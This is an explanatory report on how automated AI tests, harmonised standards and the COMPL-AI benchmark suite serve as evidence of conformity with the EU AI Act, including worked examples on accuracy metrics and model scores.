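# Automated AI tests as evidence of legal conformity

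## What counts as evidence that an AI system conforms to the law

An automated AI test feeds a fixed set of inputs to an AI model or system and scores the outputs. Developers built such tests to compare models. Researchers, software vendors and some regulators have since also used them as evidence that a product conforms to the law. They take a clause of a law or standard, choose tests that seem relevant to it, and treat the score as a sign of compliance. The practice exists in different forms in the European Union, China and New York City.

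Laws on AI state duties in general terms, such as "an appropriate level of accuracy", while engineering teams want tests they can run and pass. How far a test score can show that a duty has been met depends on what the duty covers, who checks it, and what other evidence the law accepts. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, covers all three in detail. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, describes the law as the first comprehensive legal framework on AI worldwide.

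The Act sorts AI by risk. It bans nine practices, such as social scoring, and mostly leaves low-risk systems alone. It places the heaviest duties on high-risk AI systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a product that already needs an outside check, such as some medical devices, or a safety component of such a product. It can also be high-risk because its use appears in Annex III, a list of eight areas that includes biometrics, education, credit scoring and hiring. General-purpose AI models, such as large language models, have separate rules.

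For example, a company that develops software for sorting job applications and sells it under its own name is a provider, and the employers who use it are deployers. Annex III covers hiring, so the software is high-risk, and the company will have to show that the software meets the Act's requirements before selling it.

### How EU product law divides the work

The Act's procedure comes from older European product laws. Since 1985, under a policy called the New Approach, EU legislators have limited such laws to "essential requirements" and left the technical details to standards, according to a document published by the European Ombudsman. For example, the law on toys forbids small parts that could choke a young child, and the standard specifies a cylinder of fixed size that no part may fit inside.

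For the AI Act, the Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write harmonised standards, which are European standards written at the Commission's request to give technical detail to a law. Before such a standard has legal effect, the Commission checks it against the Act and, if satisfied, has its reference published in the EU's Official Journal, as the Commission's *General FAQ* explains. Authorities then presume that a product that follows the standard meets the requirements the standard covers. This is called a presumption of conformity, and it does not extend to other requirements, so following a standard on record-keeping would not create a presumption that a product meets the requirements on accuracy.

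A provider does not have to follow a harmonised standard, but if it uses other means, the Act requires it to document them. A benchmark score can be part of that documentation, but it gives no presumption of conformity unless a standard cited in the Official Journal prescribes the benchmark. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, says that codes of practice give no presumption either, although the Commission presents them as a practical compliance tool.

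Common specifications, which the Commission can adopt itself, serve the same purpose as standards where standards are missing. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, repeats a rule from the EU's Cyber Resilience Act that a high-risk system meeting the conditions in that law counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. The evidence for those requirements then comes from a procedure under the Cyber Resilience Act.

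The provider first prepares technical documentation, which must demonstrate compliance and give authorities enough information to check it. Smaller companies may use a simplified form. Depending on the kind of system, the provider then carries out or commissions a conformity assessment, the procedure that establishes whether the system meets the requirements.

- For most Annex III uses, including hiring, the provider assesses itself. The Act calls this internal control.
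- For biometric systems, the provider may choose internal control only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise it must go to a notified body, an organisation that an EU state has designated to carry out conformity assessments.
- For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the provider follows the procedure in the law on that product, and the AI requirements become part of it.

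*Article 43*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, gives the rules for Annex III uses, but the 2026 amendment has replaced its wording on regulated products. Some manufacturers can avoid an outside check by applying harmonised standards. Under the amendment, they may do so for a product containing high-risk AI only if standards or common specifications also cover every AI requirement in Articles 8 to 15. The amendment also provides that including high-risk AI in a product does not by itself oblige the manufacturer to choose an outside assessor.

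*Annex VI*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets out three checks for internal control. The provider checks that its quality management system meets Article 17, examines its technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the requirements, and verifies that the design process and the plans for monitoring after sale match the documentation. The annex prescribes no test, so test results are considered only as part of the documentation. The company that ran the tests also decides whether they suffice, an arrangement that critics dispute.

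*EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) describes the steps that follow a completed assessment. The provider signs an EU declaration of conformity, puts the CE mark on the product, and then registers the system in an EU database. By signing, the provider takes responsibility for the statement that the system complies. If the provider later modifies the system substantially, it must repeat the assessment. This doesn't apply to changes in a system that keeps learning after sale, if the provider planned those changes in advance and described them in the original documentation.

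### What the duties apply to

Articles 8 to 15 of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) set out the requirements for high-risk systems. Article 8 generally requires compliance with the rest, and Article 17 adds a duty to run a quality management system. A test on a language model produces evidence about the model's answers, so its relevance to each duty depends on whether that duty concerns the model's behaviour, the whole system in use, or the company. The Act does not sort its articles this way, and some fit more than one category.

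| Article | What the provider must do | What the duty mainly concerns |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Identify, estimate and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and test before sale | The organisation, with tests of the system |
| 10, data governance | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, and examine it for bias | The organisation's handling of data |
| 11, technical documentation | Keep a file that demonstrates compliance | The organisation |
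| 12, logging | Build the system so that it records events automatically | The whole system |
| 13, information for deployers | Explain what the system does, its limits and how to use it | The whole system in use |
| 14, human oversight | Design the system so that people can monitor, override and stop it | The whole system in use |
| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Reach an appropriate level of each and keep it up | The model's behaviour and the whole system |
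| 17, quality management | Maintain written policies, procedures and lines of responsibility | The organisation |

Article 15 of the EU AI Act is the article best suited to benchmarks. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, the Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and ways of measuring accuracy and robustness. But the article sets no figure for either. An "appropriate" error rate for software that sorts job applications may be intolerable in a device that helps a surgeon. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identified legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions, so even here, what to measure is open to argument.

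The European Commission's *Article 9* also obliges providers to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's intended purpose. The provider therefore has to choose the measure and the pass mark before running the test, with a particular use in mind. A public benchmark of general reasoning ability meets neither condition by default. The hiring company could adopt one, but it would have to explain why a score on, say, school science questions bears on ranking applicants for a nursing job.

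The rest of Article 9 mostly requires judgement. The provider must consider foreseeable misuse and likely effects on minors and other vulnerable groups, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must revisit these questions throughout the system's life, using what it learns after sale. Tests can inform the decision about remaining risk, but someone still has to make it.

A model score also provides little evidence about whether a provider has met its duties concerning the people who use the system. Suppose the hiring software displays a ranked list with no reasons, and a recruiter with four hundred applications and one afternoon accepts the top twenty. The provider's design for human oversight includes the screen, the instructions and the recruiter's ability to disagree with the ranking, none of which are tested by a benchmark run on the underlying language model.

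The company that builds the system may not be the one that built the model. The hiring company may buy access to a language model and add its own prompts, filters and ranking rules. It then bears the high-risk duties for the complete system. The model's supplier must agree in writing what information and technical access it will provide, which may include benchmark scores for the model. Those scores measure the model without the hiring company's additions.

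Model tests provide the least evidence of conformity with Article 17, which covers the company's quality management system. The European Commission's *Article 17* lists thirteen elements of that system, including a strategy for regulatory compliance, procedures for managing data, a way to report serious incidents, and a framework that makes named parts of the organisation accountable. Another element is the testing procedure, including how often the company must repeat its tests. Excellent scores would show that someone ran tests, but an assessor would still want to know whether the company has rules for when to run them and what to do after a failure.

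### Four kinds of evidence

Test results are only part of the evidence an assessor can use. The European Commission's *Annex VII* gives the fullest list in its procedure for notified bodies, which draws on documents, tests and inspections. The Act adds monitoring after sale.

**A test result** records how a particular version of a system performed on particular inputs. Its great advantage is that another person can often repeat the test. Under Annex VII, a notified body may require the provider to run further tests, and it must run adequate tests itself if it is not satisfied with the provider's. The result applies only to the version tested, so if the hiring company replaces its language model in March, a score from January does not cover the version it now sells.

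Documents can cover matters that can't be learned from a model's answers, such as where the training data came from or why the designers rejected an alternative. The notified body examines the technical documentation first, and it can have full access to the training, validation and testing data where necessary. It can get access to the trained model and its parameters only after it has exhausted all other reasonable means and made a reasoned request. Because the provider writes the documents, they need to be checked against the data or the product, or with the people who did the work.

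**An inspection of a process** does some of that checking. The notified body may visit the premises where the provider designs, develops and tests its systems, and it must carry out periodic audits to see whether the provider applies its quality management system. An auditor at the hiring company might pick one complaint from a rejected applicant and follow it through the records to see who looked at it and whether anything changed. Such an audit produces good evidence about Article 17 but rather weak evidence about the accuracy of the rankings. The auditor may, however, order more tests of the system.

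**Monitoring after sale**, which the Act calls post-market monitoring, is the collection and review of experience with systems in use. Its purpose, according to Springlex's *Article 9 Risk management system*, an online edition with the legal definitions inserted, is to identify any need for corrective or preventive action. This evidence comes from real use, including uses that nobody thought to test, but it arrives too late to support the original decision to sell. Providers can get some of this evidence earlier by testing in real-world conditions before sale, which the Act allows under safeguards.

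Some questions require several kinds of evidence. To find out whether the hiring software disadvantages an ethnic group, the company needs to compare results between groups, which may require data on applicants' ethnicity. EU law normally restricts the use of such data. The European Parliament and Council's amendment allows providers to use it to detect and correct bias where strictly necessary and where other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. The company must document why it needed the data and delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. The comparison is a test, but whether it is lawful depends on the records and controls around it.

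### From a score to a clause

A benchmark is a fixed set of inputs with a scoring rule, which developers use to compare AI models. A test suite is a collection of benchmarks or automated attacks that someone runs together to produce one report. To connect the report to a law, the suite's makers need a clause mapping, which is a table of the tests they believe are relevant to each clause. The table might list misspelled questions under "robustness" and questions about social groups under "bias".

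The tests are useful evidence only if they measure those things. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property named in its label. Suppose the hiring company wants to measure its software's accuracy. It takes ten thousand old applications, hides the recruiters' decisions from the software, and counts how often the software makes the same choice. The company labels the result "accuracy", but it has measured agreement with past recruiters. If they favoured applicants from a handful of universities, software that copies this preference will score higher than software that finds better candidates elsewhere. Getting the same number when the test is repeated does not make the label correct.

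The cylinder used to check toys for small parts is a fairly direct test of choking risk, because the size of a part affects whether a child can choke on it. Fairness in hiring has no equally direct measure, so anyone who offers a test as evidence of fairness has to argue that the two are connected, preferably with evidence from actual use.

A valid test may still cover only a small part of its clause. Misspelled questions may fairly measure how well a model copes with spelling mistakes, but Article 15 also concerns faults elsewhere in the system and deliberate attacks. Even on a valid test of the right property, a score of 87 per cent does not establish an "appropriate" level until somebody has justified 87 per cent as the pass mark for the use in question.

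A mapping can also link a clause to paperwork. *Article 15*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, turns the article into yes-or-no questions for providers. One is whether the provider has completed and recorded reports of robustness tests under difficult or imperfect conditions. This is sensible to check, but a "yes" establishes only that the reports exist. A provider whose system failed every test could also answer yes, so a reader who wants to know about robustness has to read the reports.

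### Which duties apply in December 2026

The AI Act takes effect in stages. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives these dates, which include the changes made in 2026:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions, a duty to support staff knowledge of AI, and the original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, and governance rules |
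| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties, and enforcement of the rules already in application |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material; deadline for certain older generative systems to mark their output |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |

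On 6 December 2026, the bans, the transparency duties and the rules for general-purpose models apply. Articles 9 to 15 and Article 17 do not yet bind anyone. They would have applied to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council postponed them because standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready. Most of the standards were still in development in October 2026. The postponement did not affect the part of the Act that contains the article on conformity assessment, but that article has little practical effect until the requirements apply.

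The amendment also removed machinery from the products to which these requirements apply directly. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

A vendor who reports in December 2026 that hiring software "passes Article 15" is therefore reporting on a duty that does not yet apply. The tests may still be useful preparation, because a company that first learns in late 2027 that it has no record of where its training data came from will struggle to reconstruct one.

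Some systems will remain outside the new requirements even after the dates in the table. If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it may keep selling the same type and model without a new assessment, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Hiring software for private employers that was first sold in November 2027, for example, has no such deadline. If the provider replaces the underlying language model, the software's exemption will largely depend on whether authorities treat the replacement as a significant change.

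## European harmonised standards and the absence of pass marks

The AI Act sets no figure for how accurate a high-risk system must be, or for how much risk may remain when it goes on sale. For a provider who needs such figures by December 2027, the harmonised standards mostly describe how to choose and defend them. The first of these standards now has legal effect, and others exist as drafts.

### From the first request to the first citation

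In June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the AI Act, CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI called JTC 21. National standards bodies appoint its experts, and Commission officials attend without a vote. The Commission first formally requested standards in May 2023, while legislators were still negotiating the Act. In 2025 it replaced that request with one based on the final text, C(2025) 3871, which standards catalogues list as M/613. The Commission asked for standards on ten subjects: risk management, data, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment.

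Progress was slow from the start. According to *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief that the Commission's Joint Research Centre published soon after the Act's adoption, committee members had often struggled to agree on which documents they needed and what each should cover. In February 2025 about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the drafts. The Commission later told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that they had found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements and with how the standards fitted together.

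A draft European standard normally goes through a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment through a national standards body, and then a formal vote of the national members. In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC decided that drafts for the AI Act could be published without the formal vote if the enquiry result was positive. They also decided that a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes these measures as exceptional and temporary. The boards aimed to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

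The following month, the Commission presented a package of simpler digital rules, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported. The package led to the postponement of the high-risk rules, giving the committee more time.

The first standard completed was EN 18286, on quality management systems, whose public enquiry began in autumn 2025. The catalogue entry for CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), which reproduces part of the enquiry draft, records that a formal approval vote closed on 11 June 2026, so the vote was apparently held even though the new rules would have allowed the standard to skip it. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* dates its adoption to 12 July, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication at the end of that month.

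The Commission then cited EN 18286 in the Official Journal, through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The citation took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. EN 18286 appears to be the only standard cited under the AI Act so far. The draft standard on risk management, prEN 18228, went out for public enquiry in May 2026. The draft on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, was still being written in January 2026.

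### What a provider gains from EN 18286

A cited standard moves the burden of proof to the authority. If the hiring company from the previous section follows EN 18286, an authority that doubts the company's quality management system has to show what is wrong with it. The company gets this benefit only for the quality management duties that the standard covers, chiefly those in Article 17.

The enquiry draft was fairly explicit about this limit. It defined quality as compliance with the AI Act, whereas ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, also covers customer expectations. It required the provider to have a strategy for meeting the separate requirements on risk, data, accuracy and so on. For each requirement, the provider could choose a cited harmonised standard, a common specification, another standard, or its own technical solution. One example was a maker of AI fall detectors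 that uses an in-house method based on a detailed risk assessment of that use.

No standard for accuracy has been cited yet, so the hiring company would have to use one of the other routes. It can't count on common specifications, because in February 2026 the European Commission had no plans to write any. The Commission said it might issue guidance, and would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards failed its review.

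### Annex ZA, the official clause mapping

Annex ZA, at the back of each harmonised standard, has a table matching requirements in the law to clauses of the standard. Each row usually gives a legal requirement, the clauses that cover it, and sometimes a remark, for instance that coverage is partial. In the risk management standard, a row might list Article 9's duty to test beside the clauses on test plans and test reports. Once the Commission has cited the standard, the presumption of conformity applies only to the requirements in that table, and only within the standard's scope.

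The official table starts from the Commission's request, which fixes the requirements the standards should cover. The request also obliges CEN and CENELEC to report every six months, including on how they have involved small companies and societal groups. Outsiders can comment on the draft during the enquiry. A software vendor could print a table that looks much the same, but it can pick the tests and clauses itself, and nobody has to approve the match.

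The Commission also reviews the finished standard before citing it. For the AI Act, it decided that its own staff, from the AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, would do this using a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Under the checklist, the requirements should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, any tests should be reproducible and suitable for showing compliance objectively, and the standard should avoid interpreting the law. After the standard is cited, an EU state or the European Parliament can still lodge a formal objection, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the reference.

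Under one checklist item, requirements should cover the design and properties of the product, not a company's competence or resources. The enquiry drafts of EN 18286 and prEN 18228 fit this item badly because both have a clause on staff competence. Such a clause is hard to avoid in a standard written for Article 17, because that article regulates the company.

The October 2025 measures also weaken one of the safeguards. If a draft skips the formal vote, CEN-CENELEC will deal with comments from the public enquiry in the next version of the standard. A standard could therefore be published, and possibly cited, before the committee responds to a comment that identifies a serious gap. The Commission would still review the standard before citing it, but it would have to find the gap itself.

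### What the drafts ask for

CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the enquiry draft of prEN 18228, sets no pass marks. Under its first clause, providers must establish objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the document "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

Under the draft, the provider writes a policy for deciding what risk is acceptable, identifies the hazards of its system, and estimates how likely and severe each possible harm is. It compares the estimates with its criteria, reduces the risks that are too high, and tests whether the reductions work. It then judges the overall risk that remains. The draft has separate clauses on the test plan, testing in real-world conditions, and test reports. The test plan goes into a risk management file that an assessor can read.

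Suppose the hiring company decides that its software may leave at most 3 in 100 qualified applicants off a shortlist because it misread their CVs. The company records its reasons, tests the software and measures 2.6 in 100. An assessor can check whether the company chose the limit before the test, whether its reasons make sense, and whether the test used realistic CVs. A competitor could set its limit at 6 in 100, follow the same process and pass its own test. The scope of prEN 18228 gives no basis for accepting the first limit but rejecting the second, so an authority that objects to the higher limit has to argue from the Act itself.

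Harm to fundamental rights is even harder to quantify. The EN 18286 draft takes a definition covering the severity of harm from the risk standard, with a note that severity need not be a number. For fundamental rights, the provider should consider how many people the harm affects, whether it is reversible, and whether children are at risk. An annex to prEN 18228 gives guidance on setting acceptability criteria for interferences with fundamental rights, but it is informative, so a provider can follow the standard without following the annex.

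The JRC had expected standards of roughly this kind. In its brief, it warned that it may not be possible to prescribe accuracy metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system, and it gave similar warnings about lists of robustness techniques, human oversight measures and events to log. It thought standards could at least set a common minimum for what logs contain, such as timestamps, software versions and users' decisions. For accuracy, it wanted general requirements to ensure that the metrics and thresholds a provider selects are "demonstrably appropriate".

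In its brief, however, the JRC asked for explicit criteria that providers must apply when they choose a metric and that assessors can apply when they check the choice. Documents that contain only guidance cannot support a presumption of conformity, and the JRC thought that a mass of abstract requirements would do more harm than good. It is not yet clear whether prEN 18229-2 will set criteria this explicit.

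A procedural standard can still rule out some bad evidence. The EN 18286 draft illustrated validation with a laboratory method for measuring nitrogen in water, which needs validating again before use on human blood serum. By the same reasoning, a score that measures one AI system's work well may need new justification when a company uses it for another system. This rule helps an assessor judge a general benchmark, but the assessor still won't know what score to require. China's standard for generative AI, by contrast, sets pass marks.

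### The choices behind "an appropriate level of accuracy"

An advertised accuracy of 99.8 per cent may mean very little for an app that detects skin cancer, because melanoma is so rare in the general population that software which always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) uses melanoma detection to examine four choices a provider has to make before it can call a system accurate: which metrics to use, how to balance them, how to measure them, and where to set the threshold.

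In machine learning, accuracy means the share of all answers that are correct. The AI Act uses the word more broadly, for how well a system performs the task it was designed for, so a provider may choose other metrics. Two common ones are recall and precision. For a system that detects melanoma, recall is the share of melanomas it finds, and precision is the share of its warnings that are correct.

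Take an invented test set of 1,000 moles, of which 20 are melanomas, and two models.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas found, out of 20 | 12 | 19 |
| Healthy moles wrongly flagged, out of 980 | 10 | 60 |
| Accuracy | 98.2% | 93.9% |
| Precision | 54.5% | 24.1% |
| Recall | 60% | 95% |

Model A has higher precision. A clinic with few dermatologists might defend that metric, because A would send it 22 patients, more than half of them with melanoma, while B would send 79, of whom 60 are healthy. A doctor who worries mainly about untreated cancer would defend recall, which is higher for B. Accuracy is a poor guide here, although it also favours A, because a model that never flagged anything would score 98 per cent, more than B.

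The two rankings depend on a judgement about harm. Model B finds 7 more melanomas than model A but raises 50 more false alarms. If one missed melanoma is as bad as *U* false alarms, the total harm is 8*U* + 10 for A and *U* + 60 for B. These are equal when *U* is 50/7, so anyone who thinks a missed melanoma is more than about seven times as bad as a false alarm should prefer B. Using accuracy as the metric sets *U* to 1, usually without anyone having decided that the two errors are equally bad. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues discuss such weights and point out that using any weight is open to ethical objection, because it trades a patient's death against the efficiency of a health service.

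Combining the metrics doesn't avoid the second choice. The F-score merges precision *P* and recall *R* into one number:

F = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R)

A higher β gives more weight to recall. Model A wins by 0.57 to 0.38 with β = 1, but model B wins by 0.60 to 0.59 with β = 2. A technical file that reported only the winning score would hide the choice of β behind it, so the paper favours reporting precision and recall separately. The provider then has to set a threshold for each, which again requires deciding how much each one matters.

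How the provider measures the metric matters too. Model B's recall of 95 per cent is based on only 20 melanomas, so its 95 per cent confidence interval (by the Wilson method) runs from about 76 to 99 per cent. If only two of the 20 patients had dark skin, the test would provide almost no information about how well the model works for patients with dark skin. Developers often try to match the mix of groups in the test data to the population, but this becomes difficult when they have to balance sex, age, ethnicity and diagnosis at once. The paper also notes that having images of the same patient in both the training and test data can distort the result.

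The last choice is the threshold. If the hospital requires 90 per cent recall, B passes on its measured score, but the lower end of its interval is well below 90 per cent. The provider has to decide whether to use the score or the lower end. An obvious approach is to compare the model with human doctors, but the provider must still choose between an average dermatologist and the best one. The threshold also depends on how the system is used. According to the paper, a system that replaces yearly check-ups by a dermatologist for high-risk patients should perform better than the dermatologist. A system that only supports general practitioners may not need to perform as well.

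The Act requires the provider's technical documentation to name the metrics, justify them for the particular system, and state the expected accuracy overall and for relevant groups of people. An authority can then challenge, for example, the choice of precision over recall, if it has enough access to the data and staff who understand the difference.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the harmonised standards to leave these choices to providers and ultimately to enforcement authorities, because there are no scientifically agreed error rates across so many uses, and European standards committees tend to avoid hard questions of value. The enquiry draft on risk management, published in May 2026, a month after their paper, fits this forecast. They also doubt that the more specific documents being prepared on computer vision and language processing will settle what harm is acceptable.

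### Benchmarks under Article 15(2)

Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks, which could be a second source of common measurements. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found it unclear whether anyone was developing such benchmarks or what form they would take.

The word "encourage" also doesn't commit the Commission to approving a benchmark or setting a score. A benchmark developed with its encouragement would have no special legal effect until a cited standard or a common specification prescribed it.

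Such benchmarks could still be useful. If ten makers of melanoma software ran the same well-chosen images through their systems, hospitals could compare their recall, and a regulator would notice a product far below the rest. Each hospital would still have to decide how many false alarms it could handle. Developers might also prepare specifically for a shared test, so somebody would have to keep the images secret or replace them regularly.

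### Why an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is not enough

A company waiting for European standards may already hold a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for organisations that manage AI. But the European Commission ruled this standard unsuitable for Article 17 of the AI Act, the article closest to the standard's subject.

The main reason is that, according to the JRC, international AI standards tend to address risks to an organisation's objectives, while the Act addresses risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A company could manage the first kind of risk well and still neglect the second. For the hiring company, a fault that unfairly rejects a few hundred applicants a year may be a small business risk, since few of them will ever find out or sue, but those applicants can miss out on a job.

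Even a management standard that matched the Act would provide evidence mainly about the hiring company, which would still need separate evidence that its product meets Article 15.

A company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 can probably reuse some of its records and procedures for EN 18286, whose draft included a table of correspondences between the two standards. The company would then have to add what the European standard requires for the Act.

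### The dispute over who writes the standards

JTC 21 is drafting rules on how companies should judge risks to fundamental rights, so who sits on the committee matters more to the public than it would for a standard on screw widths. Its members do not have to tell the public whom they work for. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that studies lobbying in Brussels, raised this with the European Commission in late 2024. It objected that there were no public minutes or list of participants, and asked whether this allowed for democratic control. The Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), which prints the group's questions, replied that transparency was a key principle of the standards organisations and part of their code of conduct.

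The group took the matter to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It relied on a 2016 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and argued that rules with that status should come from an open process. The group asked the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes, and to make consultants name their clients. It also claimed that a few large companies dominated the work.

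The European Commission answered that standardisation is a private, market-driven activity and that the committee needs industry's technical knowledge. The conflict-of-interest rules for the Commission's expert groups would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider. The Commission also cited a survey of the committee's working groups in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts.

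That survey doesn't settle the matter. The results are on a platform that requires a login, so the public can't examine them. "Independents" could include the consultants whose clients the campaigners want to know about, and a head count doesn't show who has the time to draft text and attend every meeting. The Commission acknowledges that long procedures and the cost of taking part make it hard for societal groups to contribute.

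Some of those groups do have influence. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller companies, chairs the working group for standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The European Trade Union Confederation leads a task group on inclusiveness, and the consumer body ANEC has experts in every working group. According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. CEN-CENELEC maintains that JTC 21 has drawn the widest participation ever in European AI standardisation and that the enquiry remains open to all.

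Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho decided the case on 25 November 2026. She found no maladministration by the Commission, according to the summary in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and that its review of finished standards was meaningful. She also suggested ways for it to be more open, which the European Ombudsman announced two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The decision concerned the Commission's conduct and did not address whether a private committee should be doing this work.

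The standards set no pass marks, so the committee has not decided how much discrimination or error people must tolerate. It has left that decision initially to each provider, which also carries out the conformity assessment for most Annex III uses. Critics who want to challenge a particular threshold may therefore learn more from a provider's technical file than from the committee's minutes. Providers give that file to authorities on request, but not to the public.

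The standards themselves are somewhat easier to obtain. In 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that the public interest required the Commission to disclose harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission considers a standard part of EU law only once the Official Journal cites it. On that reading, it has had to disclose EN 18286 on request since October 2026, but it can still refuse to release the committee's drafts and minutes.

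## COMPL-AI and the translation of the AI Act into language model benchmarks

In October 2024, when most of the European standards were still early drafts, ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian research institute INSAIT and the ETH spin-off LatticeFlow AI published COMPL-AI, a runnable test suite for large language models that follows the structure of the AI Act. *COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, 2024) presents it as the first comprehensive technical interpretation of the Act for such models.

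The free tools available at the time were mostly questionnaires for working out a system's risk category. Stanford researchers had compared models with a draft of the Act in 2023, but without running benchmarks. COMPL-AI was therefore the first full mapping of the Act's clauses to scored tests.

### From six principles to 27 benchmarks

COMPL-AI starts from Recital 27 of the AI Act. A recital is an introductory paragraph that explains a law's purpose but imposes no duties of its own. Recital 27 draws on ethics guidelines that an expert group wrote for the Commission in 2019. COMPL-AI uses six of the recital's principles and omits a seventh, accountability, because the recital names it without defining it.

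They then went through the whole Act for requirements that could apply to a language model. They restated each one as a property that AI researchers already study, and placed it under a principle. Finally, they chose benchmarks for each property, most of them from existing research. The result was 12 requirements with 27 benchmarks:

| Principle | Requirements with a benchmark | Examples of what the model has to do |
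|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | None | Nothing |
| Technical robustness and safety | Robustness and predictability; resistance to cyberattacks | Answer exam questions that contain typing errors; keep a password secret |
| Privacy and data governance | Suitable training data; no copyright infringement; protection of users' privacy | Continue an extract from a book; complete a named person's email address |
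| Transparency | Capabilities and limitations; interpretability; disclosure of AI presence; traceability | Solve coding problems; deny being human |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Absence of bias; absence of discrimination | Answer questions about ambiguous situations; recommend films |
| Social and environmental well-being | Harmful content and toxicity | Complete a suggestive sentence |

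COMPL-AI quotes the articles behind each requirement, so readers can check the connection. For robustness it relies mainly on Article 15. One of the five robustness tests takes 500 multiple-choice exam questions and alters them in ten ways, for example with misspellings, dialect or filler words. The score is the model's accuracy on the altered questions divided by its accuracy on the originals, up to a maximum of 1. A model whose accuracy falls from 80 to 76 per cent scores 0.95, as does one that falls from 40 to 38 per cent. The test measures how steady a model's accuracy is, which is part of robustness, but a model can score well while getting most answers wrong.

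COMPL-AI also combines duties from different parts of the Act. Some apply to high-risk AI systems, some to all general-purpose AI models, and some only to the most capable of those models, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk. COMPL-AI labels each requirement accordingly. One reason to combine the duties is that a company can build a general-purpose model into a high-risk system, and then both sets of rules matter. But unless one company supplies both the model and the system, no single party owes all the duties behind the overall score. For instance, the supplier of the language model owes the copyright duty, while the hiring company owes the duties in Article 15.

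### The scores of twelve models

Guldimann and colleagues ran up to 23 of the benchmarks on nine open models and three closed ones. All twelve are now far behind current models, so the results are mainly of historical interest. Six of them give a fair picture:

| Score | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3-70B | Qwen1.5-72B | Mistral-7B | Llama 2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness and safety | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
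| Privacy and data | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Transparency | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Fairness | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Well-being | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Overall | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Smaller models did badly on robustness and resistance to attacks, almost all models did badly on fairness, and all did well at avoiding toxic text. Every model scored zero on traceability, which required a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that lets a detector recognise the model's text. COMPL-AI concluded that developers had concentrated on capabilities at the expense of other properties the Act requires.

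Each benchmark gives a score from 0 to 1. COMPL-AI averages the benchmarks under each requirement, then the requirements under each principle, then the principles to get an overall score. It uses equal weights because the Act does not rank its requirements. But when a law doesn't rank its requirements, a provider normally has to meet all of them, whereas an average lets good results on one make up for bad results on another. Mistral-7B scored 0.27 for resistance to attacks but 0.72 overall.

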